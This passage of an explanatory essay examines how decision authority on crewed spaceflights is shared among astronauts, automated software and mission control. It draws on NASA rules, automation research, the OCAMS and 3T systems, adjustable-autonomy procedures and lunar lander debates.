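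SpaceX's side of the argument is largely unknown. The company has made promises about manual control, according to The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, but the risk kept growing. Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) describes NASA and both companies as largely silent about the landers. SpaceX may believe its design already complies, or that a manual landing would be more dangerous than an automatic one. Its reasons may differ from the general arguments for automatic flight.

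The auditors worry more about Starship than about Dragon because Starship lacks a flight record. Dragon's cargo flights went to the same station, through the same atmosphere, as its crewed ones. Starship will have no such history at the Moon when astronauts first board it. Creech explains in *NASA's Human Landing System* that both companies must first land an uncrewed vehicle there. But one success is very little evidence, because by the same 95 percent standard as before, it rules out only crash rates above 95 percent. The test will also exercise only the automatic system, since no astronauts will be on board to try the crew's controls.

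The terrain makes the choice harder. Slopes near the Moon's south pole reach 20 degrees, while NASA's limit for the landers' tilt is 8 degrees, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. Starship is 52 metres tall, and the auditors warned that its momentum could tip it over after touchdown. The Sun is always low at the pole, and the long shadows make slopes difficult to judge by eye, which favours software with laser sensors. But in *Landing is only the beginning* (2026), Robert Kelso, a former Space Shuttle flight director, argues that because a descent depends on many different sensors, designers should plan for sensor failures and not just for normal performance. The company Intuitive Machines has sent two landers to the Moon, both uncrewed, and both tipped over, as Tribou notes.

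The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2025 that Starship's delays could leave astronauts without enough time or facilities to learn its controls, The Space Review reports. An automatic landing would make the lack of training less serious, but a crew who did have to take over would barely know the vehicle.

Blue Origin had not made its main decisions about manual control when the auditors wrote their report, so it has more freedom than SpaceX to design the controls in from the start. NASA has been giving the lander companies technical help with this, according to New Space Economy. The inspector general recommended that NASA study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers. NASA agreed, but its agreement does not require SpaceX to include any particular controls.

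On 27 February 2026, after the auditors had finished their work, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, turned Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit in 2027 and moved the first landing to Artemis IV in 2028, which gave NASA some more time. Isaacman had commanded the private Crew Dragon flight of September 2021.

The dispute appears to be still unresolved. A later article by the inspector general's office, *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*, still describes the two sides as disagreeing, and neither NASA nor SpaceX seems to have announced a settlement by early December 2026. NASA has not chosen the lander for the first landing. It will wait until testing shows which one is the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

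On 14 November 2026 software landed an uncrewed Starship after 14 orbits of the Earth. The ship slowed, turned upright and came down between two mechanical arms on its launch tower, which caught it. The booster that had launched it the day before was not caught. Its engines stopped too soon on the way back, and its guidance system detected that it was out of position and steered it away towards the Gulf of Mexico. *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026) describes both returns. People usually want a pilot to make decisions such as abandoning a landing that has gone wrong, but here software made that decision. However, the tower stands at a precisely surveyed spot, and the vehicle can use satellite navigation to find it. A lander at the Moon's south pole will have a less certain target, and near the surface it may not have enough fuel to go elsewhere.

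### People who only monitor

The main objection to automatic flight is that people who only monitor a machine become worse at taking over from it. Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including the rare emergencies that the designers could not solve. The operator then has to take over in the most difficult conditions, with skills that have faded from disuse.

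In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simulated flying task in which a program watched the engines for them. The volunteers caught about a third of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. Software's steady performance, one of the main arguments for using it, seems to make people check it less.

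Endsley and Kiris (1995) found that people who had been relying on full automation in a navigation task had a poorer grasp of the situation, and took longer to make decisions after the automation failed, than people who had been working by hand. Designers who count on the crew as a backup should therefore expect the crew to take longer to understand a fault as the software does more of the flying.

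The evidence on hand-flying skills is more reassuring. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that a joystick alone would not solve the problem. None of this evidence gives a failure rate for astronauts, because these were airline pilots with thousands of hours of flying experience and the other experiments used simple tasks on the ground.

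Defenders of automatic flight have some good replies. Boredom is unlikely to be a problem during a lunar landing, which took about twelve minutes on Apollo. Crews can also practise flying manually. Three hours into the Artemis II mission in April 2026, the astronauts flew Orion themselves to gain experience "that cannot be readily gained on the ground" (NASA, 2026). But this also supports critics of automatic flight, because it implies that practising in simulators is not enough.

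Their strongest reply is that the objection counts against using people as a backup at all. If monitors notice failures late and are slow to understand them, the override will save fewer spacecraft than its supporters think. The money would then be better spent on a second flight program, written separately so that it does not share the first one's errors.

Supporters of crew control answer that designers cause the decline and can prevent it by giving the crew real work during the descent, such as choosing the landing site and flying the last stretch. They can also point to Boeing's Starliner in 2024, when manual control helped the crew cope with failed thrusters. The 747 simulator results give them some support, since the pilots who kept their minds on the flight while the automation flew did better at the thinking tasks. But an airline pilot can practise on an easy approach in clear weather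 several times a month, whereas a lunar crew will land only once and so has to practise in a simulator or well away from the ground.

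## The case for leaving decisions to mission control

Supporters of ground authority want mission control to decide what the spacecraft does and when, and the crew and software to carry out those decisions. Crew control and automatic flight both leave the final decision on board. Supporters of ground authority expect a large team with all the data to decide better than a few tired people in a cabin, but they accept that the crew or the software must act alone when there is no time to call Earth.

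For spacecraft in Earth orbit, mission control has some advantages over the crew. A fresh team takes over several times a day, while a crew that has worked on a fault all night has nobody to relieve it. Controllers can compare a strange reading with years of stored data, call the engineers who designed the part, or test a repair before anyone touches the spacecraft. Houston keeps duplicates of the laptops on the International Space Station, so controllers can look for a software fault without disturbing the crew's machines, according to Hall, Clancey and colleagues in *ISS Operations Cost Reductions through Automation of Real-Time Planning Tasks*.

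A large team can also check its own decisions. Suppose a controller misses one bad command in 20. If an equally careful colleague also checks each command, and their errors are independent, the two together miss only one in 400. The second check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. In January 2015 nearly everyone had ruled out the data fault behind the ammonia alarm, so extra reviewers who shared that belief would have added little.

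Frank notes that support from Earth has also let NASA spend less by flying smaller crews in simpler, lighter vehicles. Without that support, a spacecraft would need to carry much of mission control's expertise on board, in its crew or its software.

### Inside the control room

Each controller in the front room of the station's mission control has several supporting controllers in a back room, according to Sierhuis, Clancey and colleagues in *NASA's OCA Mirroring System*. Frank divides their work into monitoring the spacecraft, planning its activities, carrying out the plan and managing faults. The plans have to fit together, so the team that plans how to point the solar arrays and the team that plans the crew's day must resolve any conflicts before either plan goes ahead.

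Flight director Mary Lawrence describes her role as "the final decision-maker" in Nextgov's *Everything You'd Want to Know About NASA Mission Control* (2017). Another controller, the capsule communicator or capcom, talks to the crew so that they don't have to take instructions from a dozen specialists at once.

Decisions that allow more time go to people outside the control room. Van Cise's *Insights from NASA's International Space Station Mission Control* separates the control room's real-time decisions from engineers' offline analysis and the station programme's oversight. Senior managers take over when there are weeks to decide, as they did in 2024 when they brought Boeing's Starliner home without its crew.

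Each team on the ground has the authority to send commands to the part of the station it runs. Controllers in Houston run the American segment, and those in Korolev, near Moscow, run the Russian one. Controllers in Tsukuba run the Japanese modules, and a team near Munich runs the European laboratory. Dempsey writes that each team is responsible for its own systems, but NASA is responsible for making them work together and for the safety of the whole station.

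The plan for a given day comes under formal control about a week ahead. From then on, nearly every change, however small, needs a written request and the agreement of the planners, the flight director and the rest of the team. Hall and colleagues mention as many as 100 requests on the day before the planned day.

### Flight rules

Controllers make many of their decisions before launch and record them as flight rules. They also write procedures that list the steps for carrying out those decisions. For example, a rule might set how many cooling pumps must be working before a spacewalk can start, and a procedure would list the commands for restarting a failed pump.

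Engineers and the international partners help develop the rules. The team then tests the rules in simulations and corrects weak points before the flight, according to a NASA presentation on flight preparation. Trainers also simulate failures that are unlikely ever to happen. Dempsey credits such training with preparing controllers to think of using the lunar module as a lifeboat on Apollo 13, the 1970 Moon flight on which an oxygen tank exploded.

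Agreeing on a rule early gives specialists months to argue about it and work out its consequences. During the flight, they only have to recognise the situation. In the formula for help from Earth, 2*d* + *w* < *T*, a flight rule shortens the working time *w* but not the signal delay *d*. If the crew or the software can apply the rule themselves, though, they don't have to wait for a signal. Mission control can therefore use flight rules to decide in advance how to handle emergencies that its commands would reach too late.

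Mission rules work badly when the situation differs from the one they were written for. The Gemini 6 crew would have ejected unnecessarily if they had followed the rules.

### The flight director and the commander

A flight director is in charge of the station's operations at all times. The commander has the highest authority among the people on board, but must follow the flight director's instructions and the flight rules. The partners agreed on these requirements in a code of conduct for station crews, which NASA has included in *Space Flight*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations.

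The commander may act alone in some cases, such as changing the crew's daily routine to deal with unexpected events, do urgent work that protects the crew or the station, or carry out critical flight operations. So a commander facing an ammonia alarm could order everyone into the Russian segment without asking Houston. The flight director decides anything beyond the commander's authority and hears any complaint about how the commander has used that authority. Crew members also need the flight director's permission to alter or remove equipment, unless the immediate safety of the crew or the station requires the change.

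The code oddly separates authority from responsibility. The flight director directs the mission, yet the commander is "ultimately responsible, and solely accountable" to the flight director for its success. A commander could therefore be held accountable for a plan that people on the ground wrote and ordered.

NASA has a different regulation for its other missions, except commercially licensed ones, and it would cover a NASA flight to the Moon. It gives the commander "absolute authority" to do whatever he or she thinks necessary for the safety of the people on board, including using physical force. The commander answers to the flight director in normal conditions, but not in an emergency. The regulation does not define an emergency, so the two could disagree about whether one had begun. The commander would presumably prevail, since the power to protect the crew depends on the commander's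 own judgement.

Neither regulation gives any authority to software. When the station's software stopped the fans in 2015, it was applying a decision people had made years earlier.

### Controlling the spacecraft from Earth

Mission control can use its authority only if it can operate the spacecraft. Clause 4.4.3 of NASA's human-rating standard requires that people be able to monitor, operate and control a crewed spacecraft remotely where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. Clause 4.4.1 sets the same conditions for the crew's controls, so NASA wants both the crew and people elsewhere to be able to take control.

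NASA's *HR-43*, a page of its software engineering handbook, justifies the clause on the grounds that the crew will sometimes be unavailable or will leave one vehicle for another. If astronauts take a lander down to the Moon, for example, somebody has to look after the spacecraft they left in orbit. Mission control will usually do this, but the crew might do it from their new location. The clause does not require constant radio contact, only enough to meet its conditions.

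In the same handbook, NASA suggests that controllers could override an automatic abort that faulty sensor data had triggered. Such an override seems realistic for a slow abort in orbit, but not for an abort during launch.

Remote control also lets people on the ground cause accidents, and the rule on inadvertent actions covers controllers as well as the crew. NASA counts ground software as critical if a fault in it could lead to a catastrophic event or an abort. The handbook's advice includes encrypting commands, verifying who sent them, and testing remote control with long delays and unreliable links.

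### Software agents and the station's files

Mission control has handed some of its own work to software. One well-documented example is OCAMS, which moves files between Houston and the station.

Before 2008, a back-room controller transferred files to and from orbit by hand. This controller was called the OCA officer, after the Orbital Communications Adapter, the link that carries the files. The officer sent up schedules, procedures, email and newspapers, and brought down photographs and health data. The officer then had to repeat many of the transfers on duplicate laptops in Houston to keep them identical to the ones in orbit. The officer also checked that the files had loaded, wrote a log for the next shift and told the people waiting for them. The work involved three separate networks with different security levels, so the officer carried files between them on a USB stick.

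Researchers from NASA's Ames Research Center studied the officers' work for six months and simulated it. They represented each officer as an agent, a program that does a particular job and exchanges messages with other agents. In a second simulation, new agents did the copying and logging, and the researchers then turned those agents into working software called OCAMS. Its first version had nine agents. Three chose actions by applying written rules, and six passed data to and from other programs. OCAMS was therefore conventional software, although its designers called it an agent system.

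NASA introduced the software gradually. The team spent six months persuading engineering boards to approve connecting the three networks. The first version, in July 2008, updated only the duplicate laptops. It ran on a separate computer that the team could isolate if something went wrong, which helped reassure managers who doubted that automation belonged in mission control. The officer could overrule the software's choice for each file. The officers also insisted on being able to return to the manual method at any time, partly so that trainees could still learn it.

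By 1 December 2008 OCAMS had processed 128,311 files and copied 19,711 of them to the duplicate laptops, Sierhuis and colleagues report. About 14 percent of the copied files had a problem that an officer had to deal with. The simulation had predicted that copying would fall from about 6 percent of a shift to 0.4 percent. If each problem file took as long as copying it by hand, the true figure was

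0.4 + 0.14 × 6 = 1.24 percent,

a saving of 79 percent instead of the predicted 93. This is an estimate based on the simulation, since it does not come from timing the officers at work.

Later versions of OCAMS archived files, delivered them and notified the recipients. Hall and colleagues estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the officer's ground tasks were automated after the September 2009 release. In 2011 OCAMS also began to send and fetch files by itself, but a person still had to request each transfer and the flight director had to approve it. NASA planned to close the officer's round-the-clock post in 2012.

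A separate project to automate written messages to the crew went less smoothly. Its first version relied on a commercial document editor, and the team tested it thoroughly before putting it into use. The crew and controllers knew what the messages should look like, and they soon noticed formatting errors that the tests had missed. In rare cases, the program had also deleted some of the content. NASA returned to the old method and released a replacement about six months after the first version.

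NASA could risk such experiments because it did not consider these files critical to the safety of the crew or the station. OCAMS is good evidence that software can do clerical work in mission control while people keep the right to approve it, but much weaker evidence about software that diagnoses a failing life-support system.

### AI assistants on the ground

NASA is now developing a digital assistant for harder questions. MERAIDA, described in a presentation for a February 2026 technical meeting (NASA, 2026), is for the engineers who support the Orion capsule's flight software from the Mission Evaluation Room. They can ask it questions, and it searches Orion's documents to help them diagnose faults and make decisions. It presumably uses a language model. At the time of the presentation, NASA listed its use in the main control centre as a partnership still in progress.

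Uncrewed missions have tried something similar. *A RAG-Enabled Large Language Model with Knowledge Graph Integration*, by Haddad, Weber and colleagues, presents an assistant for two payloads on Intuitive Machines' second lunar lander. The assistant finds relevant information, which a language model then uses to answer questions.

Mission control is a fairly safe place to try such systems. A wrong answer could still mislead a controller, but colleagues can challenge it and look up the original document. A crew member alone with the same assistant would have fewer ways to check its answers.

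### How far the ground's authority can reach

The case for leaving decisions to mission control is strongest in Earth orbit, where controllers can see nearly everything and reply almost at once. NASA expects to keep them in charge there and was recruiting another class of flight directors in October 2026, according to *NASA Opens Applications for Next Class of Flight Directors* (Low, 2026).

Spacewalks depend on quick replies from mission control. Astronauts outside the station rely on controllers to monitor most of the data, and they wait while the ground writes or changes procedures. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill cite evidence in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation* that this would not work with long delays or breaks in contact. An astronaut on Mars who asked Earth about a stuck bolt could wait 44 minutes for an answer. Three such waits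 would take up more than two hours of a spacewalk that might last six or seven.

The crew could not simply take over the controllers' work. Plans for deep-space missions assume crews of three to six, and Caldwell and colleagues observed that a small crew on a simulated Mars mission had more information than it could easily handle. Taking authority away from the ground may therefore give more of it to software than to astronauts.

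Defenders of ground authority reply that delay prevents only immediate control. They can point to the Mars rovers, which people on Earth direct despite the delay. Scientists choose the targets, and drivers send a destination and points along the way. The rover then finds its own path around obstacles. In the same way, mission control could plan a Mars crew's week, search the data for slow faults and advise on repairs that can wait a day. It could also audit what the crew and software did and improve the flight rules.

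Leaving decisions to mission control is reasonable for most of a mission, but a crew with a leaking cabin can't stop and wait for instructions, as a rover in trouble usually can. Advice from Earth may also be out of date when it arrives. For example, the crew may have already repaired a pump that Earth is telling them to shut down, so someone on board needs the authority to ignore the instruction.

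## The case for shifting authority as conditions change

The crew, the software and mission control are each better placed to decide in some conditions than in others, and conditions change during a flight. An astronaut who could isolate a leak during the day may be asleep when one starts at night. Controllers can help with an urgent fault near the Moon, but Mars is too far away for them to help in time. Supporters of adjustable autonomy therefore oppose giving any of the three permanent authority over a job.

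They also want to save the crew's time. A NASA plan from the 1990s allowed each astronaut at a Mars base one hour a day for monitoring, maintaining and repairing equipment. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, written in about 1998 by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, compares this with a test in which four people lived in a sealed chamber in Houston. Maintenance and repair alone took them roughly an hour and a half a day, even though they had help from engineers outside around the clock and the chamber held only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would need.

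### What can change, and who may change it

Dorais and colleagues wanted software that could move between many levels of autonomy while it was running, instead of having only the automatic and manual settings found on many machines. They list four things that could change: how complex a command the software can carry out, how many subsystems it controls, when it may override a person, and how long it runs alone.

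They use a Mars rover as an example. The command "go straight 10 metres" leaves the software little to decide, while "find evidence of stratification in a rock" lets it choose the route, the rock and how to use the instruments. An astronaut could also take over only the camera while the software kept driving, or drive while the software blocked any command that would overturn the rover or drain its batteries. In that last case the software overrides the person, whereas NASA's human-rating rules protect the person's ability to override the software.

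A person, another system or the software itself may change the software's level of autonomy. The aim is for people to be able to step in at any level but seldom need to. This can also make the software simpler, because a program that can request help is easier to write than one that must handle every rare problem alone.

People can step in sensibly only if they know what the software is doing. Dorais and colleagues want displays that someone can scan quickly for the equipment's current state, recent actions and any configuration changes. They also want the crew to see a plan while the software is still building it, compare it with the previous plan and with alternatives, and change its goals before it is final. For example, if the planner postpones a wheat harvest to free power for a repair, the crew should learn this before they go to the plant chamber.

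### Three layers of control software

NASA's Johnson Space Center and the company TRACLabs built software of this kind, called 3T after its three tiers. Engineers wrote its procedures and models, so it was conventional software, although its builders described it as AI.

The bottom layer consists of skills, small programs connected directly to the hardware. A skill might keep water at a set acidity by continually adjusting the flow of acid. A sequencer in the layer above turns skills on and off and checks the results. If it switches on a heater and the temperature doesn't rise, it can switch on a second one. The planner at the top works out which tasks to do over hours or months, within the limits of power, supplies and crew time. It has to look far ahead because wheat takes 60 to 80 days to grow.

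When a layer cannot do its job, it passes the problem to the layer above. A skill that can no longer hold the acidity steady alerts the sequencer, which tries another method. If that fails, the planner makes a new plan. A person can take the place of any layer. For example, an engineer could choose the overall strategy and leave the valves to the software, or set the valves by hand.

NASA used 3T in the sealed-chamber test, which lasted 91 days in the autumn of 1997. Plants in a separate chamber turned the crew's carbon dioxide into oxygen, and an incinerator burned solid waste. The software moved gases between the chambers around the clock for 73 days. An engineer could switch off automatic control of oxygen, redirect the gas and then hand control back to the software. The engineer's commands still passed through the software, which did not overwrite them. The software also prompted engineers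 for laboratory results that no sensor could supply.

With 3T, the engineers' workload fell from at least 112 hours a week to about 18 to 20. In earlier tests they had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support workstation. Moving the gases with 3T took 6 to 8 hours a week, plus 6 hours every four days for an incineration and 3 hours every 16 to 20 days for a harvest. The comparison may overstate the reduction, because the older figure may cover more equipment than the gas system.

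In a longer test, 3T controlled a water-recovery system with about 200 sensors and actuators. It ran the system unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, almost 99 percent of the time, according to Freed, Bonasso and colleagues in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*. The engineers kept someone there overnight for the first three months, until they trusted the software alone. After that they rarely watched the equipment, and when something failed, they needed considerable time to work out what had happened, much like the people in the monitoring experiments.

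The layers also failed in a way their designers had not planned for. About every six weeks, faulty data from the wider computer network cut the sequencer off from the skills. About an hour later the skills crashed too, leaving the pumps at their last settings. One pump emptied a tank and drew air into a filter's membranes, ruining them. The team then added timers so that the skills would put their equipment into a safe state if they received nothing from the sequencer for about five minutes. A lower layer therefore needs some authority of its own when the layer above fails.

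### Assigning each step of a procedure

Astronauts and controllers already work from written procedures. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, used these to divide the work, giving each step one of three settings:

- Manual: a person carries out the step, while the software keeps track of the place in the procedure and prompts the person when it is time to act.
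- Consent: the software carries out the step after a person approves it. If the person refuses, the software stops the procedure.
- Automated: the software carries out the step as soon as the necessary conditions hold.

Only people may change these settings, and only before the procedure starts. Flight rules can require human approval for a step, and software cannot carry out a step that has no suitable sensor or remote command. Each procedure contains both the manual and automatic methods wherever the rules allow both, so NASA would not have to recertify it each time someone changed a setting.

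The researchers had to write down knowledge that the existing procedures left out, such as what must be true before a step begins and what shows that it has worked. Crews usually learn this in training. Recording it helps astronauts as well as software, because an astronaut doing the step by hand can check the same conditions.

The team tried this on a detailed simulator of the International Space Station, using a fault in which a power switch trips and cuts off everything connected to it. They ran the 16-step repair procedure once manually and once with 8 steps automated, and it worked both times. The second run seemed quicker because nobody had to find the right display for each reading, but the researchers call this evidence anecdotal. The test also covered only one fault on a simulator, so it is weak evidence of how a tired crew would manage the settings.

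### A leaking coolant loop at three settings

A hypothetical spacecraft has two coolant loops, one of which is leaking. The procedure for isolating the leak has four steps. A flight rule requires human approval for step 3 because that step shuts down equipment the crew may be using. Step 4 uses a valve with no motor or sensor.

| Step | Setting | Senses | Decides | Acts | Confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
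| 1. Stop the pump if the fluid level is falling | Manual | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| | Consent | Software | Crew | Software | Software |
| | Automated | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| 2. Close the motorised valves on either side of the leak | Manual | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| | Consent | Software | Crew | Software | Software |
| | Automated | Software | Software | Software | Software |
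| 3. Shut down spare equipment and cool the rest with the other loop | Manual | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| | Consent (the highest the flight rule allows) | Software | Crew | Software | Software |
| 4. Close a hand valve behind a panel | Manual (the only one possible) | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew |

Suppose the pump will run dry and burn out four minutes after the level starts to fall. Working manually, the crew might take 30 seconds to notice, two and a half minutes to find the readings and rule out a bad sensor, and 90 seconds to stop the pump. That is four and a half minutes, which is too long. In the consent setting, the software has already gathered the readings, so the crew might need 30 seconds to notice, a minute to check and five seconds to approve. The automated setting would stop the pump almost at once.

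But if the leak would take a day to empty the loop, the crew would lose nothing by working manually. If the leak were fast and the crew were asleep, they might need five minutes to wake up and reach a display, so even consent would be too slow. They would have to set step 1 to automated before going to bed.

If the reading is false, however, software at the automated setting would stop a healthy pump. That would do little harm if the crew could restart it, but shutting down equipment in step 3 might ruin an experiment. It therefore makes sense to automate urgent steps that are easy to undo and keep human approval for those that are damaging or hard to reverse, even within the same procedure.

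### NASA's scoring tool

In 2003, NASA engineers were designing flight-management software for the Orbital Space Plane, a crewed vehicle that the agency later cancelled. They needed to decide how much of each job the software should do. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski describe the tool they built, an early version of what NASA later called the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool (FLOAAT).

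The tool sorts the software's functions into four types: observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Each type has its own scale from 1, where people do everything, to 8, where software does everything and shows them nothing. At levels 3 and 4 of the deciding scale, a person and the computer both rank the options, with the person's ranking counting for more at level 3 and the computer's at level 4.

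Someone who knows the function then answers 35 questions about it. Some are about trust, including how well designers can foresee every situation and whether a person could tell when to override the software. Others are about costs and benefits, including the time available, the danger to the crew and the number of lines of code. The answers give two numbers, the highest level people would trust and the highest level whose benefits justify its costs. The lower of the two is the recommended level. Some questions are scored in the opposite direction to others, which makes it harder for users to steer the score towards a result they already want.

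The team scored 137 functions, including these:

| Function | Trust limit | Cost-benefit limit | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command the secondary engines to finish the climb to orbit | 6.87 | 7.13 | 6.87 |
| Carry out a launch-pad abort | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |
| Decide on a launch-pad abort | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Choose a landing site | 4.09 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Diagnose the effects of a degraded system in orbit | 4.71 | 2.88 | 2.88 |

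Functions during launch tended to score highest, as expected when time is short. Deciding functions tended to score lowest, which Proud and colleagues attributed to NASA's long habit of leaving decisions to people. The lowest recommendation was for diagnosing a degraded system, the kind of work controllers had to do during the ammonia alarm. Cost and benefit kept that recommendation low, although people would have trusted the software with more.

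FLOAAT's scores could only rank functions against one another. The team had not yet calibrated the tool, so a score of 5 did not necessarily correspond to level 5 on the scale. The questions also did not account for the split between the spacecraft and the ground. A later thesis, *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* (2009), tested two functions built at the recommended levels and judged FLOAAT "reasonably accurate", but that is a small test. Engineers also use FLOAAT to pick a level while they are designing the vehicle. Freed and colleagues object to fixing the level then, because mission managers know least about the software at the start and may want to give it more freedom as they gain experience.

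### Modelling control of a lunar outpost

*Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment* (Alemany, Morse and Easter, 2007) addresses a similar question for several missions at once. It models a crew living at a lunar outpost, a replacement crew flying out from Earth, and a rover exploring elsewhere on the Moon.

The model split each decision into seven stages: sensing, summarising, analysing, deciding, confirming, commanding and executing. A person or a computer, on Earth or in space, could do most of these. The model calculated how likely each arrangement was to produce the right decision in the time available. Its inputs included how much information the decision needed, how quickly each party could process it, the crew's training and health, and the speed and reliability of the radio links.

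The researchers compared four arrangements. In the first, controllers decided with help from their computers. In the second, the flight crew decided with help from computers. In the third, the crew described what they saw to controllers, who decided without computers. In the fourth, the onboard computer proposed a decision and the crew confirmed it.

During the flight to the Moon, both arrangements that relied on ground controllers did badly because data was delayed and partly lost in transmission. Computers tended to do better at routine work and people at unexpected problems. Alemany and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the flight crew or the computer did better overall on that flight, naming the crew in one passage and the computer in another. Choosing the best arrangement for each decision worked better than using any one arrangement throughout.

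A made-up example shows why. Suppose a flight requires one routine navigation decision and one repair. The computer gets the navigation right 99 percent of the time and the repair 60 percent. The crew get them right 95 and 90 percent of the time. The chances of getting both right are

computer alone: 0.99 × 0.60 = 59 percent,
crew alone: 0.95 × 0.90 = 86 percent,
computer for navigation, crew for the repair: 0.99 × 0.90 = 89 percent.

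In a model like this, a mixed arrangement is almost certain to do at least as well as the crew or the computer alone, because the better party makes every decision and switching between them carries no penalty. Alemany and colleagues acknowledge that they left out any penalty for transferring authority too often. If the switch from computer to crew went wrong more than about 4 percent of the time, the mixed arrangement in the example would do worse than the crew alone.

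Two of their other results support shifting authority more directly. When three decisions had to be made at once, controllers gave the most important one the resources it needed and did worse on the other two. Passing those two to other parties recovered much of the loss. The outpost crew became much worse at operating the rover if they went six months without practice, while the computer's performance fell slowly and steadily as its hardware aged. The crew's skill at running the outpost held up better because they used it every day. So people on a spacecraft may need to do some work that software could do better today, to stay able to take over later.

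All these figures rest on placeholder estimates, and the model's time units are arbitrary. The results can therefore suggest which way authority should shift as conditions change, but not when a real crew should hand it over.

### People and software as a team

Some researchers think that dividing up tasks is the wrong place to start. Critics say that scales of automation treat people and software as interchangeable parts. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports this criticism along with replies by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who argue that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and help researchers measure how automation affects people's workload and performance.

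*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts with what the parties need from each other. A blind person needs a guide dog to find a safe path, but this help creates a new need, because the dog relies on the person to choose the destination. In the coolant example, the software needs an astronaut to close the hand valve, and the astronaut needs to know when the software has moved the equipment to the other loop, because the equipment may overheat if the valve is closed before then. A list of who does each step would reveal this problem only if it also included what each party must tell the other.

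Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say that software must be observable, so that people can see what it is doing and will do next, and directable, so that they can easily redirect it when they see a need. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, add that people and software must be able to predict each other's actions.

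Klein and colleagues warn that making software more adaptable can make it less predictable, which is a problem for adjustable autonomy. If the software took on more work whenever the crew seemed tired, the crew would have to predict both whether it would take a job and how it would do it. This would presumably be harder with a learned system, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows.

Automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. When ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, the autopilot can correct the resulting roll without alerting the crew. They may notice nothing until the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority, and then they have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. The usual remedy is an alarm set at a fixed threshold, but it often sounds too early or too late.

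Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, told a 2026 aviation conference that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their own limits and call for help, so a person must watch them and try to step in fast enough. According to Aerospace America (2026), she also disputed the idea that pilots mainly cause errors. Something technical malfunctions on roughly 20 percent of normal airline flights, and pilots usually deal with it as part of the job. She wants software that reports what it is doing and why, and explains its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp. These lessons come from aviation, where crews fly far more often than astronauts do.

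### Confusion about the current setting

A crew can make a serious mistake if they are wrong about which setting the software is in, a problem engineers call mode confusion. Klein and colleagues note that highly automated airliners often leave pilots wondering what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same digits set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate.

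Adjustable autonomy could create many more modes. A 16-step procedure with three possible settings for each step has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations. Nobody could test them all or remember which one was active. Designers could instead offer a few named combinations, such as "crew asleep" or "maintenance", and show the setting beside each step. This would make the software somewhat less flexible but easier to predict.

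Temporary changes are especially easy to forget. During the water-recovery test, engineers sometimes flushed tubes by hand, which lowered the pressure and triggered an automatic shutdown. The team added a command that disabled the shutdown for 20 minutes but left the warning on. The time limit protected the equipment if somebody forgot to turn the shutdown back on. But if the work took 25 minutes, the software would regain authority before the person had finished, so a timer like this should warn people before it runs out.

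Handing control back to the software is risky even when everyone knows the setting. Freed and colleagues point out that software often cannot detect what a person did while in charge. If an astronaut forgot to reopen a valve that has no position sensor, the software might start a pump against the closed valve. Sending manual commands through the software, as in the 1997 chamber test, lets it record them. When an astronaut uses a wrench instead, the software has to infer the result from other readings or ask the astronaut to confirm it.

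### Who may change the setting

Dorais and colleagues allow people or software to change the level of autonomy, while Schreckenghost and colleagues allow only people. Leaving the choice to people makes the software more predictable, but it is little use if the crew are unconscious. The software could prompt the crew, wait two minutes and act if nobody answered. But an astronaut struggling with a stuck valve might not answer either, and would not want the software to open it.

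People can also give conflicting commands. Suppose controllers on Earth see signs of a bad sensor on a spacecraft at Mars and send a command to set step 1 to manual. The command arrives up to 44 minutes after the readings it was based on. By then the crew may have replaced the sensor, set the step to automated and gone to sleep. If the software always follows the last command it receives, the crew will be unprotected while they sleep. The software should instead check whether the conditions behind the command still hold and, if they don't, leave the setting alone and report the conflict.

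Mission control could also set the limits before the flight and let the crew choose within them. Schreckenghost and colleagues' procedures already work this way, since the procedure writers specify whether a step must be manual, must be automated or may be either. An unforeseen emergency might require the crew to go beyond those limits, and the commander's emergency authority would be of little use if the software had no command for lifting them.

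### Responsible for what software decides

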